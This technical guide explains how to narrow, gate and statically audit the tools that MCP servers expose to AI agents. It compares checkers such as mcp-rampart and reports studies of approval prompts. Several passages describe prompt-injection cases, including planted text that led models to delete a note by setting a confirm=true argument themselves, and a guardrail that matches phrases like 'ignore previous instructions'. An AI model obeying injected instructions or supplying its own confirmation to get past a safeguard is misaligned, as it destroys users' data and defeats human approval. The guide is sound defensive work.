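A developer can often narrow a route by fixing some of its arguments. FastMCP's documentation, as reproduced by Context7, includes an example that hides an argument called `delete_everything` from the model. The function still uses the argument's default value, so the auditor has to check that the default is the safe one. A handwritten tool can go further:

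```python
@mcp.tool
async def change_delivery_address(customer_id: int, address: str) -> str:
    reply = await client.patch(
        f"/customers/{customer_id}",
        json={"delivery_address": address},
    )
    return "Address changed." if reply.is_success else "The change failed."
```

This tool can change only the delivery address and returns a short confirmation instead of the customer's whole record. An attacker might still want to redirect a parcel, so the procedure includes checking the narrower tool's effect and reach as well.

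Fixed arguments restrict only calls made through the tool, whereas a limited credential restricts every request made with it, including any that an agent sends directly. OWASP gives the example of an agent that recommends products. It needs to read the products table, so its database account should have read-only access to that table and no access to others. If the API issues only keys with broad access, a developer can keep the key in a small separate program that forwards only approved requests. The agent must not be able to read that program's settings.

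For changes that are hard to check in advance, a developer can split the work between two tools. `preview_price_change` returns a code and a list of the products the change would affect, and `apply_price_change` accepts only that code. In the earlier mug example, the preview would have listed every product in the shop. The tool server has to store the exact change with the code and reject the code if the products have changed since the preview. This split catches mistakes better than attacks, because a model that follows an injected instruction can call both tools unless a person sees the preview first.

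A developer can make a deletion tool less dangerous by having it soft-delete records, with a separate job to remove them permanently after, say, 30 days. Staff need a way to restore the records, and the agent must not have a tool that permanently removes them early.

A tool can also leave the sensitive step to staff. For example, `request_refund` might add the request to a queue, and a staff member would then issue the refund in the dashboard. The tool server's credential then can't be used to issue refunds, and the person who decides doesn't have to be the one talking to the agent. But customers wait longer, and someone has to work through the queue.

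### Approval steps

An approval step works only if the person reads the request and understands it. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. The 97% rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the permission requests are probably harmless.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing most prompts with an automatic check. Still, even if people refused three times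 as often when doing their own work, they would approve most of the dangerous commands.

Smaller studies suggest why. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files, and human review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

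Better prompts help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asked to send the auditor `report.csv`, a harmless-looking file that it had built from the raw invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the prompt:

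| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of reorganising them is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two versions is compatible with no effect. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were there to judge requests and saw many unsafe ones, so they were probably more alert than somebody approving prompts in the middle of other work, which may be why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers.

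For the shop's refund tool, a bare prompt might show `refund_order(order_id=7731, amount=480)`. A more useful one would be:

```text
Refund £480.00 to the card ending 2210?
The customer paid £48.00 for order 7731.
Reason: a note that the customer added to the order.
The shop cannot recall this money once it is sent.
```

The extra zero is now obvious, and so is the source of the reason. The last line follows *Let the Agent Do It?*, which suggests showing users whether they can recover from an action and warning them more strongly when they can't. The client normally writes the approval prompt, so a developer who wants this wording may have to build the approval into the tool or the API, as OWASP permits. Whichever program requests approval should take the facts from the system's records rather than the model's summary, and request approval again if the arguments later change.

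People also need to see fewer prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step, which fits Anthropic's finding that users examine plans more critically. Users can also approve a limited kind of action, such as sending email only to addresses at their own company. Participants in *Options, Not Clicks* granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often when the system helped them do so. If an agent would still interrupt its users constantly, the auditor should narrow more of the routes.

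### Tool annotations

Some clients use tool annotations to decide when to ask for approval. MCP defines four that describe a tool's behaviour, all of them optional:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify anything | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
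| `openWorldHint` | The tool interacts with outside people or systems | True |

The defaults are worst-case values, so a client should treat a tool without annotations as capable of destroying data. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, many servers omit the annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

During the protocol's original design, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. They had good reason to be cautious, because a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files.

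A developer can also mislabel a tool by mistake. If they set `readOnlyHint` for every GET route, `GET /orders/next` gets the label even though it isn't read-only, and the client may then call it without asking the user. The auditor should base the labels on what each handler does. A tool that combines several actions needs a label that fits the most dangerous one. Each label describes only one tool, so labels can't identify dangerous combinations such as the lethal trifecta. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering six proposals to change the annotations, but it can only make recommendations.

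Annotations are most useful when one company runs both the tool server and the client, because the client then has grounds to trust them. But the blog reports that no MCP client lets users filter tools by annotation or includes annotations in its approval prompts. The nearest equivalent in production is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on. Many of the others presumably need to make changes. If a company wants its agent only to read, it should turn on that mode itself, since most users may never do so, and back it with a read-only credential.

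## How static checks for unsafe exposure are built

A reviewer's decisions about a tool list start to go out of date when somebody adds a route. A static audit automatically repeats the mechanical part of the review, usually at every build or server start. It reads the application's code, route table or API description without sending requests to the routes.

### The common design

Such programs read different things, but most follow roughly these steps:

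```text
routes   = collect every route
findings = empty list

if routes is empty:
    stop with an error

for each route:
    facts = method, path, description, parameters, response fields, login rule
    for each rule:
        if the rule matches the facts
           and no recorded exception covers this route and rule:
            add the route, the rule, its severity and some advice to findings

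print findings, most severe first
if any finding is severe enough to block:
    stop the build or the server
```

From the shop's API, the program might collect `DELETE /admin/users/{id}`. One rule matches `/admin/` in the path and another matches the DELETE method, so the route produces two findings. If either finding is severe enough, the build fails until a developer withholds the route or records a reason for exposing it.

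The check for an empty list of routes is easy to forget. Without it, a program that reads the wrong file finds no routes, reports no problems and lets the build pass.

Most rules only compare text, for example by checking a route's path against a list of worrying words. The results therefore depend mainly on which facts the program collects and what severity its author assigned to each rule.

### The eight checks in mcp-rampart

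mcp-rampart is a Python package that turns a FastAPI application into a tool server and audits the tools it creates. Miloud Belarebia develops it on GitHub, in the repository `miloudbelarebia/mcp-rampart`. In late May 2026, the newest version in the release feed from PyPI (2026), Python's package index, was 0.4.0, published on 14 May. The project is young, with four releases in about half an hour the day before. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, gives its maintenance a C and marks its quality as untested.

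A developer adds a few lines after the application's routes:

```python
shop_tools = MCPRampart(app)
report = shop_tools.audit()
report.print_text()
if report.has_blockers():
    raise SystemExit(1)
```

In the sample code for *mcp-rampart*, the first line creates the tools, the second returns the findings, and the last two stop the server from starting if there are critical findings. According to its PyPI description, the package refuses to start the server in that case, but the developer has to write those last two lines. Without them, the server starts regardless of what the audit found.

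Because the package runs inside the application, it can use `app.routes`, FastAPI's own record of its routes. Suppose the shop has this one:

```python
@app.get("/customers/{id}", response_model=Customer)
async def get_customer(id: int):
    """Look up one customer."""
    return await find_customer(id)
```

mcp-rampart gets the path from the route, the parameter types from the function's signature and the description from its docstring, the text in triple quotes. It gets the response fields from `Customer`, a class that declares what the reply contains. If that class has an `email` field, the route produces a finding about personal data. None of the checks depends on the code in the function's body, so a handler can delete something without affecting the result.

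These are the eight checks in version 0.4.0:

| Severity | Check | Trigger | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | `EXPOSED_AUTH` | The path matches `/auth/`, `/login`, `/token`, `/oauth` or similar | Danger |
| Critical | `EXPOSED_ADMIN` | The path matches `/admin/`, `/internal/`, `/debug/` or similar | Danger |
| High | `MISSING_DOCSTRING` | The tool has no description | Documentation |
| High | `SENSITIVE_PARAM_NAME` | A parameter's name contains `password`, `token`, `api_key` or similar | Danger |
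| High | `PII_IN_RESPONSE` | The response declares fields such as `email`, `phone` or `ssn` | Danger |
| Medium | `DESTRUCTIVE_METHOD` | The route uses DELETE, PUT or PATCH without an explicit consent flow | Danger |
| Low | `UNTYPED_PARAMETER` | Three or more parameters have no declared type and default to text | Documentation |
| Low | `WILDCARD_RESPONSE` | A GET route declares no response type | Documentation |

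Only critical findings stop the server from starting, and only a route's path can make a finding critical. `DELETE /admin/users/{id}` stops it because the path contains "admin". If a developer moves the same handler to `DELETE /users/{id}`, the finding drops to medium and the server starts. The package's description doesn't explain how the destructive check recognises a consent flow.

There is a practical case for the medium rating, because a check that blocked on every DELETE route would stop most applications at the first run, and many developers would then remove the check. Of the 42 APIs that Mastouri and colleagues compared with their tool servers, 32 have DELETE routes. But Tadata, the company behind FastAPI-MCP, takes deletion more seriously and advises developers not to expose PUT or DELETE endpoints "unless absolutely necessary".

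The package also includes a runtime guardrail that compares the arguments of each tool call with 27 patterns typical of prompt injection, such as a request to ignore previous instructions. This catches injected text that the model copies into a call, but it wouldn't catch a manipulated model that calls `delete_customer` with `id` set to 4182, because that is an ordinary argument.

### Whether the check has to run inside the application

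Belarebia argues that the audit "literally cannot exist as a proxy". A proxy between the client and the tool server relays a message that calls `delete_user`, but the message doesn't include the route behind that name. This is true of tool calls. However, a proxy also relays the tool list, and a developer can run checks on the OpenAPI description without a proxy at all. Here is how much of the information that the eight checks need is available in each place:

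| Check | OpenAPI description | Tool list |
|---|---|---|
| `EXPOSED_AUTH`, `EXPOSED_ADMIN` | Yes, in the path | Only if the tool's name or description reveals it |
| `DESTRUCTIVE_METHOD` | Yes | Only if an annotation or the wording reveals it |
| `MISSING_DOCSTRING`, `SENSITIVE_PARAM_NAME` | Yes | Yes |
| `PII_IN_RESPONSE` | Yes, if it declares the response | Only if the tool has an output schema |
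| `UNTYPED_PARAMETER` | Yes | Partly, because the converter may have filled in a type |
| `WILDCARD_RESPONSE` | Yes | No, because output schemas are optional |

The claim therefore holds for the two checks that block, as long as the proxy has only MCP messages. Other checks can use a tool list. The PyPI page for *mcpxray* describes a program that scans either a server's source code or a captured copy of its tool list.

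An audit can work from an application's OpenAPI description without running inside the application. FastAPI generates this description from the application's routes, so it normally contains the paths, methods and response fields that mcp-rampart reads from the code. Glama's *OpenAPI Doctor* describes a program that uses only the OpenAPI file. The program flags routes with no login requirement if they use POST, PUT or DELETE, or if they take a record's identifier. mcp-rampart's eight checks don't test for login requirements. Belarebia plans to add support for reading OpenAPI descriptions in version 1.0.

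A check that runs inside the application can find hidden routes. In FastAPI, setting `include_in_schema=False` on a route removes it from the API description but not from `app.routes`. The application's own record of its routes is also safer to use than a handwritten description, such as CTFd's, which omitted more than a third of the routes.

However, the audit works only with FastAPI, and Python must import the application first, which runs any top-level code in its files. A build machine may lack what that code needs. FastAPI-MCP's Auth0 example, for instance, can't finish importing without four settings, one of which is a secret. A program that reads an OpenAPI file isn't limited to FastAPI and doesn't have to import the application.

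### The run on the FastAPI-MCP examples

Belarebia ran the audit on five of the official examples for FastAPI-MCP. Four examples passed. Each had two medium findings, and one example also had a high finding. The fifth shows how to log in through Auth0, a commercial login service. It had three critical findings, six high and one low, so the audit blocked it.

The three critical findings concern `/oauth/authorize`, `/oauth/register` and `/.well-known/oauth-authorization-server`. Belarebia concludes that the official example exposes these routes to language models, but the available code and documentation suggest that FastAPI-MCP probably didn't expose them.

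The example's source code, which Glama reproduces, declares only two routes, `/api/public` and `/api/protected`. The setting `setup_proxies=True` makes FastAPI-MCP add the OAuth routes, which adapt a login service to MCP clients. According to Tadata's *FAQ*, endpoints that a developer adds after creating and mounting the tool server don't become tools unless the developer calls `setup_server()` again, which the example never does. So the OAuth routes became tools only if FastAPI-MCP added them before it built its tool list.

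An older version of tadata-org's FastAPI-MCP code builds the tool list from the application's OpenAPI description when the program creates the server. It adds the server's own `/mcp` routes later, when the program mounts the server, and hides them from the description. That version has no OAuth support, so it can't show whether FastAPI-MCP offered its OAuth routes to a model as tools. If those routes follow the same pattern, it never did.

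mcp-rampart builds its own tools, and it builds them from `app.routes`, where the OAuth routes would appear once FastAPI-MCP had added them. The critical findings may then be correct about the tools that mcp-rampart itself would create from this application, but wrong about the ones that FastAPI-MCP creates. Anyone with an Auth0 account could check by starting the example and requesting its tool list. If the list contains only `public` and `protected`, the example was safe in this respect.

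If the OAuth routes did become tools, some would be more dangerous than others. By default, the registration endpoint returns a fixed client ID and secret, which would end up in the model's context. But an MCP client calls that endpoint before the user has logged in, so presumably anyone who can reach the server can get the same secret without a model. The `.well-known` route is public by design and publishes the addresses a client needs to log in. mcp-rampart rates both routes critical because it checks only the words in the path.

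The other findings are also less informative than the totals suggest. The example's two declared handlers have no docstrings, which presumably accounts for two of the six high findings. They also declare no response types, so version 0.4.0 should produce at least two low findings. The published result has only one, so Belarebia probably ran an earlier version that lacked the response check.

In the four examples that passed, the two medium findings are presumably a route that updates an item and one that deletes it. If so, a team that took a pass to mean the routes were safe to connect would have let a model delete records.

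### Linters for OpenAPI descriptions

Several converters include a linter, a program that checks an OpenAPI description against a set of rules, but many of those rules may only predict whether the conversion will work. The `doctor` command in openapi-to-mcp reports missing server addresses, missing operation identifiers, colliding tool names and login schemes that it can't handle. Two of its checks matter for safety, because colliding names can make a deletion look like a lookup, and a reference to an undefined login scheme leaves the auditor unsure who may call a route. The command doesn't check for routes that delete things.

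The meaning of "critical" can also differ between tools. Playbooks' *openapi mcp server* describes another converter whose `validate` command reports "critical issues" such as missing operation identifiers and schema errors. An API could pass that check with every administrative route exposed, while mcp-rampart could flag a harmless `GET /internal/health` as critical. An auditor who receives a report with no critical findings should check which problems the program classifies as critical.

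mcp-openapi-doctor does consider danger. It sorts the tools that a description would produce into safe reads, writes and destructive calls. In its sample output, two GET routes are safe reads, a PUT route is a write and a DELETE route is destructive. A read-only option leaves only the safe reads. If the method alone decides the label, `GET /orders/next` would count as a safe read.

The program also scores the whole description for agent readiness, based partly on clear operation names, good documentation and warnings on destructive routes. This score is useful for tracking whether a model will understand the tools, but it is a poor test of whether routes are safe to expose, because a developer can raise it by improving descriptions without withholding any routes. If a score were the share of routes with no problem, an API with 99 harmless routes and one that returns login links for other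 staff would still get 99%.

The PyPI package *mception* audits whole MCP servers rather than individual routes. It bases its verdict on both a score and the worst finding, so a high score can't cancel out one serious problem. It rates a server unsafe if the score is below 60 or there is any critical finding, and safe only if the score is at least 85 and there are no high-severity or critical findings.

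A static check should also list the operations behind its verdict. OpenAPI Doctor's free version returns only "secure", "review" or "insecure", and the list of offending operations requires a paid key. Without that list, a developer who gets "insecure" still has to read the whole API description to find the problem.

A team can write its own rules with Spectral, an open-source linter for OpenAPI and similar files. This rule requires a recorded decision for operations that look destructive:

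```yaml
rules:
  destructive-route-needs-decision:
    description: Record whether an agent may call this operation.
    severity: error
    given:
      - "$.paths[*].delete"
      - "$.paths[?(@property.match(/purge|reset|import|replace/))].post"
    then:
      field: x-agent-decision
      function: truthy
```

The first `given` line selects every DELETE operation, and the second selects POST operations whose path contains one of four words. The `then` part requires each selected operation to have a non-empty `x-agent-decision` field, which might contain "withhold" or "gate". In FastAPI, a developer can add the field through the `openapi_extra` argument. By default, Spectral's command-line program fails on errors but not on warnings, so with `severity: error`, a violation of this rule fails the run.

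In the shop, the rule flags `DELETE /customers/{id}` and `POST /products/import`. It also flags `POST /addresses/import/check`, which is harmless. The developer only has to add one line to resolve that false alarm, because the rule requires a decision instead of forbidding the route. The rule misses `POST /orders/{id}/refund` because the path contains none of the four words.

A stricter version drops the words and requires a decision on every operation:

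```yaml
    given: "$.paths[*][get,put,post,delete,patch]"
```

This rule fails the build for every new route in the API description until somebody has considered that route, much as an allowlist keeps out routes that nobody has named. It can't misclassify a dangerous route as safe because it doesn't classify routes by danger. The first run on an old API with hundreds of routes will take a lot of work. Developers may also copy the same value onto each new route to get the build to pass.

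### Labels from a language model

A word list works only if it includes the words that developers use. A language model can recognise that `POST /staff/{id}/offboard` probably removes somebody's access, even if "offboard" isn't on a list.

The best available figures on such labelling come from Mastouri and colleagues, whose tool filter uses topic labels that GPT-4.1 assigns to routes. The model's labels had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.86 when compared with labels that people had assigned to part of the data.

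The labels describe topics and come from each route's tags, so these figures don't measure how well a model recognises dangerous routes. If the shop's refund route has the tag "orders", the model might correctly label it "inventory", but an auditor couldn't tell from that label that the route pays out money.

Even with a recall of 0.86 for danger, the model would miss about seven dangerous routes if an API had 50, and nothing in the output would distinguish them from the safe ones.

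For an audit, the model needs the handler's code and specific questions about it. It could fill in a record like this for each route:

```json
{
  "route": "POST /orders/{id}/refund",
  "moves_money": "yes",
  "evidence": "payments.refund(order.charge_id, amount), line 48",
  "can_be_undone": "unknown"
}
```

The evidence lets a reviewer check the answer in seconds. The model should also be allowed to answer "unknown", since a handler's code rarely shows whether somebody can recover a payment. Comments in the code can contain injected instructions, particularly if outsiders contribute to the project, so a comment that a route is safe shouldn't count as evidence.

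Rules and models can work together, as in Mastouri and colleagues' program for repairing API descriptions. The program first applies six fixed rules, one of which matches when the vendor's documentation mentions authentication but the description declares no login scheme. GPT-4.1 then checks whether each mismatch is genuine, and the program changes nothing if the model rejects it.

That order suits repair, where a mistaken change can break a working tool. In a safety audit, wrongly rejecting a finding would hide a dangerous route, so the model should be able to add findings but not remove them. If it classifies a finding as a false alarm, it can attach its reason and leave the decision to a person.

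Model output can also vary between runs, so a build can pass one day and fail the next with the same code. A team can avoid this by saving the model's labels in a file beside the code and rerunning the model only when a handler changes. Reviewers then see changed labels alongside the code change that caused them.

### Severity and blocking

mcp-rampart gives a missing description a higher severity than an exposed deletion. An undocumented `GET /products/{id}` therefore ranks above a well-documented `DELETE /customers/{id}`. Belarebia's reason is that a model without a description will guess and call the wrong tool. This does happen, but choosing the product lookup by mistake costs almost nothing. A missing description is serious mainly when the route can do damage, so a better rule would check for both.

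Mixing the two kinds of check also makes progress hard to judge. A team could spend a day writing docstrings and remove most of its high-severity findings without reducing the model's ability to delete customer records. Separate reports avoid this problem. The documentation team can work through its report at its own pace, and the build can depend on the unsafe-exposure report.

The severity of a danger finding should be based on the route's recorded effect, if there is one. A route marked both "permanent" and "wide" could block the build regardless of its path, and a route with only one of those marks could block it until the route has an approval step. Words in the path are still useful for assessing new routes that nobody has reviewed.

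Several findings together can also be grounds for blocking. mcp-rampart's runtime guardrail blocks a call that matches two medium patterns, but its audit never blocks on medium or high findings, however many there are. A route that takes a password, returns personal data and deletes a record would produce two high findings and one medium, and the server would still start.

It is safer for the check to block a build, where a failure only delays a release, than to block start-up. The tool server in mcp-rampart is part of the web application, so `raise SystemExit(1)` stops the application too. If the shop restarts at night after a power cut and the audit finds a new critical problem, customers can't buy anything until somebody fixes it. At start-up, the program could instead leave out the tool server, or just the tools with blocking findings, and still run the shop.

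openapi-to-mcp's linter, `doctor`, exits with code 0 if it finds nothing, 2 if it finds only warnings and 3 if it finds blocking errors. Build systems generally treat any nonzero code as a failure, so warnings will also block the build unless the build script makes an exception for code 2. A script that ignores the exit code will print the findings but let the build pass, even if there are blocking errors.

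An old API may have dozens of blocking findings on the first run. Some teams would save these as a baseline and block only on new findings, which lets work continue but leaves the worst routes exposed. A baseline is easier to justify if the team withholds the routes in it from the model until someone has reviewed them.

### Recorded exceptions

Every audit will eventually flag a route that the team has good reason to expose. mcp-rampart's advice is to exclude any route with a critical finding, which is right for an administrator's delete route but not for a health check that the support agent needs. Its description mentions a way to bypass the runtime guardrail for a route, but not a way to accept an audit finding and give a reason. Until a later version adds custom rules, a developer who wants to accept a finding has to replace part of the auditor with their own code. Deleting the two blocking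 lines is much easier, but it disables the audit for every route.

An exception should cover one rule on one route:

```yaml
- route: GET /internal/health
  rule: EXPOSED_ADMIN
  reason: Replies "ok" and nothing else.
  approved_by: platform team
  handler_fingerprint: 9f2c41
  expires: 2027-06-30
```

The fingerprint is a short code that the audit calculates from the handler's text. If a colleague later changes the health check so that it lists the shop's databases, the fingerprint no longer matches and the audit reports the finding again. The fingerprint stays the same if somebody changes a function that the handler calls from another file, so the exception also needs an end date.

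Someone other than the developer whose build failed should approve any exception, because a developer under pressure to release may accept a weak reason for one. Code-hosting services such as GitHub can require a named team to approve changes to the file that lists the exceptions, so that somebody else reviews them before they take effect.

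## What static checks miss and wrongly flag

A static check can pass a dangerous route (a false negative, which lowers recall) or flag a harmless one (a false positive, which lowers precision). False positives waste reviewers' time, and after enough of them reviewers stop reading the findings. A false negative does no harm until a model calls the route.

### Names and methods that hide the effect

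Rules that compare text fail when a developer uses an unexpected word. In the shop, `POST /customers/{id}/merge` combines two customer records and discards one of them, but neither its method nor its path suggests a deletion. The same rules may flag the harmless `GET /auth/password-rules`.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such rules can miss. Their program flagged a tool as possibly destructive if its name contained a verb such as "delete" or "send", unless the name began with a reading verb such as "get". It also flagged tools that had a destructive label, a description calling the action permanent, or code that asked for confirmation. To test the program, they had two language models list every tool in 40 randomly chosen repositories, and 319 of the 1,519 tools turned out to be destructive.

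The program flagged only 54 of the 319, a recall of 17%. It found another 134 but did not flag them, and it did not find the remaining 131. A separate human check suggested that about 12% of the tools the models called destructive were actually reversible or harmless, which is too few to change the overall result.

### Effects outside the handler

A handler can look harmless because the damage happens somewhere else:

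```python
@app.post("/customers/{id}/consent/withdraw")
async def withdraw_consent(id: int):
    """Record that a customer no longer wants marketing."""
    await save_preference(id, marketing=False)
    await queue.send("consent-withdrawn", {"customer": id})
```

In this example, `save_preference` updates one row in the database. A trigger, which is a rule that runs automatically when a row changes, then deletes the customer's saved addresses. A separate program reads a message from a queue and erases the customer's order history.

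A checker that reads only the handler detects only the preference change. One that also reads `save_preference` still misses both deletions, because a database trigger performs one and a program in another repository performs the other after reading the queue. The checker should therefore record any message to a queue as an unknown effect until someone identifies the programs that read it.

### Danger that depends on an argument

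Suppose the shop has a tool called `batch_customers`, which takes a list of customers and an `action`. If the action is "view", the tool returns the customers' records, and if it is "delete", the tool removes them. A checker that rates each tool as a whole must either flag the harmless use or pass the dangerous one. A rule can search for "delete" when the input schema lists the permitted actions, but if the schema accepts any text, the checker has to analyze the handler's code. If the developer splits the tool in two, they can expose the tool for viewing records and withhold the one for deleting them.

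A checker can also wrongly count an argument as a safeguard. Some developers make a deletion tool refuse to run unless the call includes `confirm=true`, but the model can supply that itself. Yao and colleagues planted an instruction to delete a note in text that the models would read. When the planted text didn't mention the confirmation argument, the models attempted the deletion 169 times and succeeded 127 times by setting the argument themselves. All five models were low-cost, and one never attempted the deletion. A rule should count a confirmation as an approval step only if the answer comes from outside the model.

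### Routes the checker never finds

Some routes don't exist until the application starts:

```python
for table in settings["editable_tables"]:
    app.add_api_route(f"/{table}/{{id}}", make_delete(table), methods=["DELETE"])
```

A loop can create a deletion route for every table named in the settings. A checker that searches the source code for paths won't find a route such as `DELETE /customers/{id}`, because that text isn't in the code. A checker that reads the running application's route table will find it, but only if the test machine has the same settings as the live site. If an administrator installs a plugin while the application is running, a list made at start-up won't include the plugin's routes.

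Tool servers cause the same difficulty. Many of the tools that Yao and colleagues' program missed were registered through tables or through wrappers around the usual registration code. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) sorted 200 projects by how they register tools. In 54 of the 100 Python projects, a line above each function marks it as a tool, which is easy to recognise. Only 30 of the 100 JavaScript and TypeScript projects used the equivalent direct form, while 44 had their own code for answering the protocol's messages. A checker that recognises only the easy forms may find some of a server's tools and miss the rest. Stopping the audit when the list of tools is empty doesn't catch this, because the list is incomplete but not empty.

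Servers also change after a check. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry. About half had changed their description, software packages or network address, and 370 had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it doesn't show changes to the tools themselves. A company that uses someone else's server should save the tool list it reviewed and compare it with the current one.

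### What a program can work out from code

No checker can decide exactly what every handler does. Suppose somebody claims to have written one that can tell whether any handler deletes a customer, and we give it this:

```python
def tidy(id):
    run_other_program()      # never touches customers
    delete_customer(id)
```

Consider a handler that runs another program and deletes a customer only if that program finishes. To be right about every handler of this form, a checker would have to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this result to all questions about what programs do, except those that have the same answer for every program. It doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether a path contains "admin".

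Despite the theorem, a checker can be right about nearly all the handlers in a particular shop. Most handlers are short, and the errors described above come from missing information. But the theorem means that a checker needs a policy for unclear cases. Reporting every effect that might happen will flag some handlers whose dangerous line never runs, while reporting only the effects the checker can establish will miss some. The safest policy for an audit is to mark unclear routes "unknown" and send them to a person.

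Data-flow analysis recovers much more than a search for words. It follows each value through the code, from the place where it enters to the places where it has an effect. For a handler that issues refunds, it might report:

```text
id      -> database read
amount  -> payments.refund, no limit found on the way
```

This tells the auditor that the route pays out money and that the model chooses how much, whatever the route is called.

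*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a static analysis for tools written in Rust. One test tool was described as only writing text to a file, but it also sent usage data over the network. The analysis found the network call but couldn't determine which file the tool would write to, because the model supplies the path each time it calls the tool. With this analysis alone, the system therefore blocked legitimate writes along with dangerous ones, so the researchers added a check that runs during the tool call.

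The researchers' analysis also does not look inside shell commands, databases or other companies' web APIs, so it would miss the shop's trigger. They expect more false alarms in Python and JavaScript, which are harder to analyse reliably than Rust.

Hou and colleagues' data-flow program found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities in tool servers. It reported possible vulnerabilities in 424 of 15,452 real servers, and manual review confirmed them in 87. But it looks only for unsafe movements of data, such as an outsider's text reaching a shell command, so it would miss a tool that deletes customer records as its developer intended. A route audit still has to flag that tool.

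### mcp-sec-audit

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes mcp-sec-audit, a program that combines a static check with test runs. The static check searches Python code and tool descriptions for keywords and text patterns. For example, `subprocess.run` indicates that the code runs a command, and `open(..., 'w')` indicates that it writes a file. Each pattern belongs to a weighted capability, such as command execution. The program adds up the weighted results to get a risk score, then rates the server's risk as low, medium, high or critical.

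The dynamic part runs the server in an isolated container. It sends the tools malicious arguments, such as file paths that point outside the permitted folder, and records through the Linux kernel which files, programs and network connections the server uses.

The researchers first ran the static part on a malicious tool they had written themselves, and it identified all three of the tool's capabilities. They then tried 491 samples from MCPTox, a benchmark of tool descriptions containing hidden instructions for the model. The program detected 367 (74.7%). The paper also reports a detection rate of 100%, but this excludes the other 124 samples, which had no explicit indicators of a capability, so it shows little more than that the program finds its keywords when they are present.

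The third test used nine deliberately vulnerable servers:

| Part of the program | Python servers detected | JavaScript servers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 2 of 2 | 0 of 7 |
| Dynamic | 2 of 2 | 7 of 7 |

The static part can't analyze JavaScript, and it gave all seven JavaScript servers a risk score of 0.0. A reader of the report could easily mistake that for a clean result. When a checker doesn't support a language, it should report that instead of giving a score.

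The dynamic result of nine out of nine is also weaker than it looks. Five of the JavaScript servers had the same score, 60.7, although their faults ranged from hidden instructions to outdated packages. The monitor may have recorded something all five do, such as loading files at start-up, instead of the faults. The test also included no safe servers, so it couldn't reveal false alarms, and a program that flagged every server would have scored nine out of nine too.

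The paper suggests failing a build when the risk is critical, but none of its published results reached that level, so the rule would have let them all through. Every MCPTox sample was rated low or medium, as was the malicious tool, even though it could run commands. The highest rating among the nine vulnerable servers was high. A team should test such a threshold on routes it already knows to be dangerous before relying on it.

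### How many alarms are genuine

Cankurt (2026), in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, ran Cisco's mcp-scanner on 33 real servers with 433 tools. The scanner raised 27 alarms, of which Cankurt judged six (22%) genuine. Eight false alarms were for prompt injection, but the scanner had matched ordinary instructions such as "You MUST call this function first". Another rule flagged the word "name" in a project tool's description as a sign of leaked personal data. A third flagged a description that mentioned `<script>` tags to explain that the tool removes them.

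Ten alarms concerned tools doing what they were built to do, such as running JavaScript in a browser. Cankurt counts these as false because they aren't hidden faults. An auditor deciding what to expose would want to know about some of them, so the share of alarms useful for that purpose is higher than 22%. The sample is also small and had only one reviewer, whose article calls the same alarm about a database tool both a false positive and a genuine concern. A second scanner reported changed tool definitions on all 33 servers, and Cankurt judged every change benign.

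Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, ran five detectors on 100 real servers and tried to reproduce each reported problem in an isolated environment:

| Detector | Problems reported | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, a general code scanner | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| mcp-scanner, reading source code | 2 | 0 | 0% |
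| A language model alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

The researchers built SCAN-MCP themselves, so this test is less independent than Cankurt's. The tool's high precision depends on filters that discard weakly supported reports. Without them, SCAN-MCP produced 519 reports, of which the researchers confirmed 168. The filters removed 325 unconfirmed reports and 44 confirmed ones. Whether to use them depends on how many reports reviewers have time to read.

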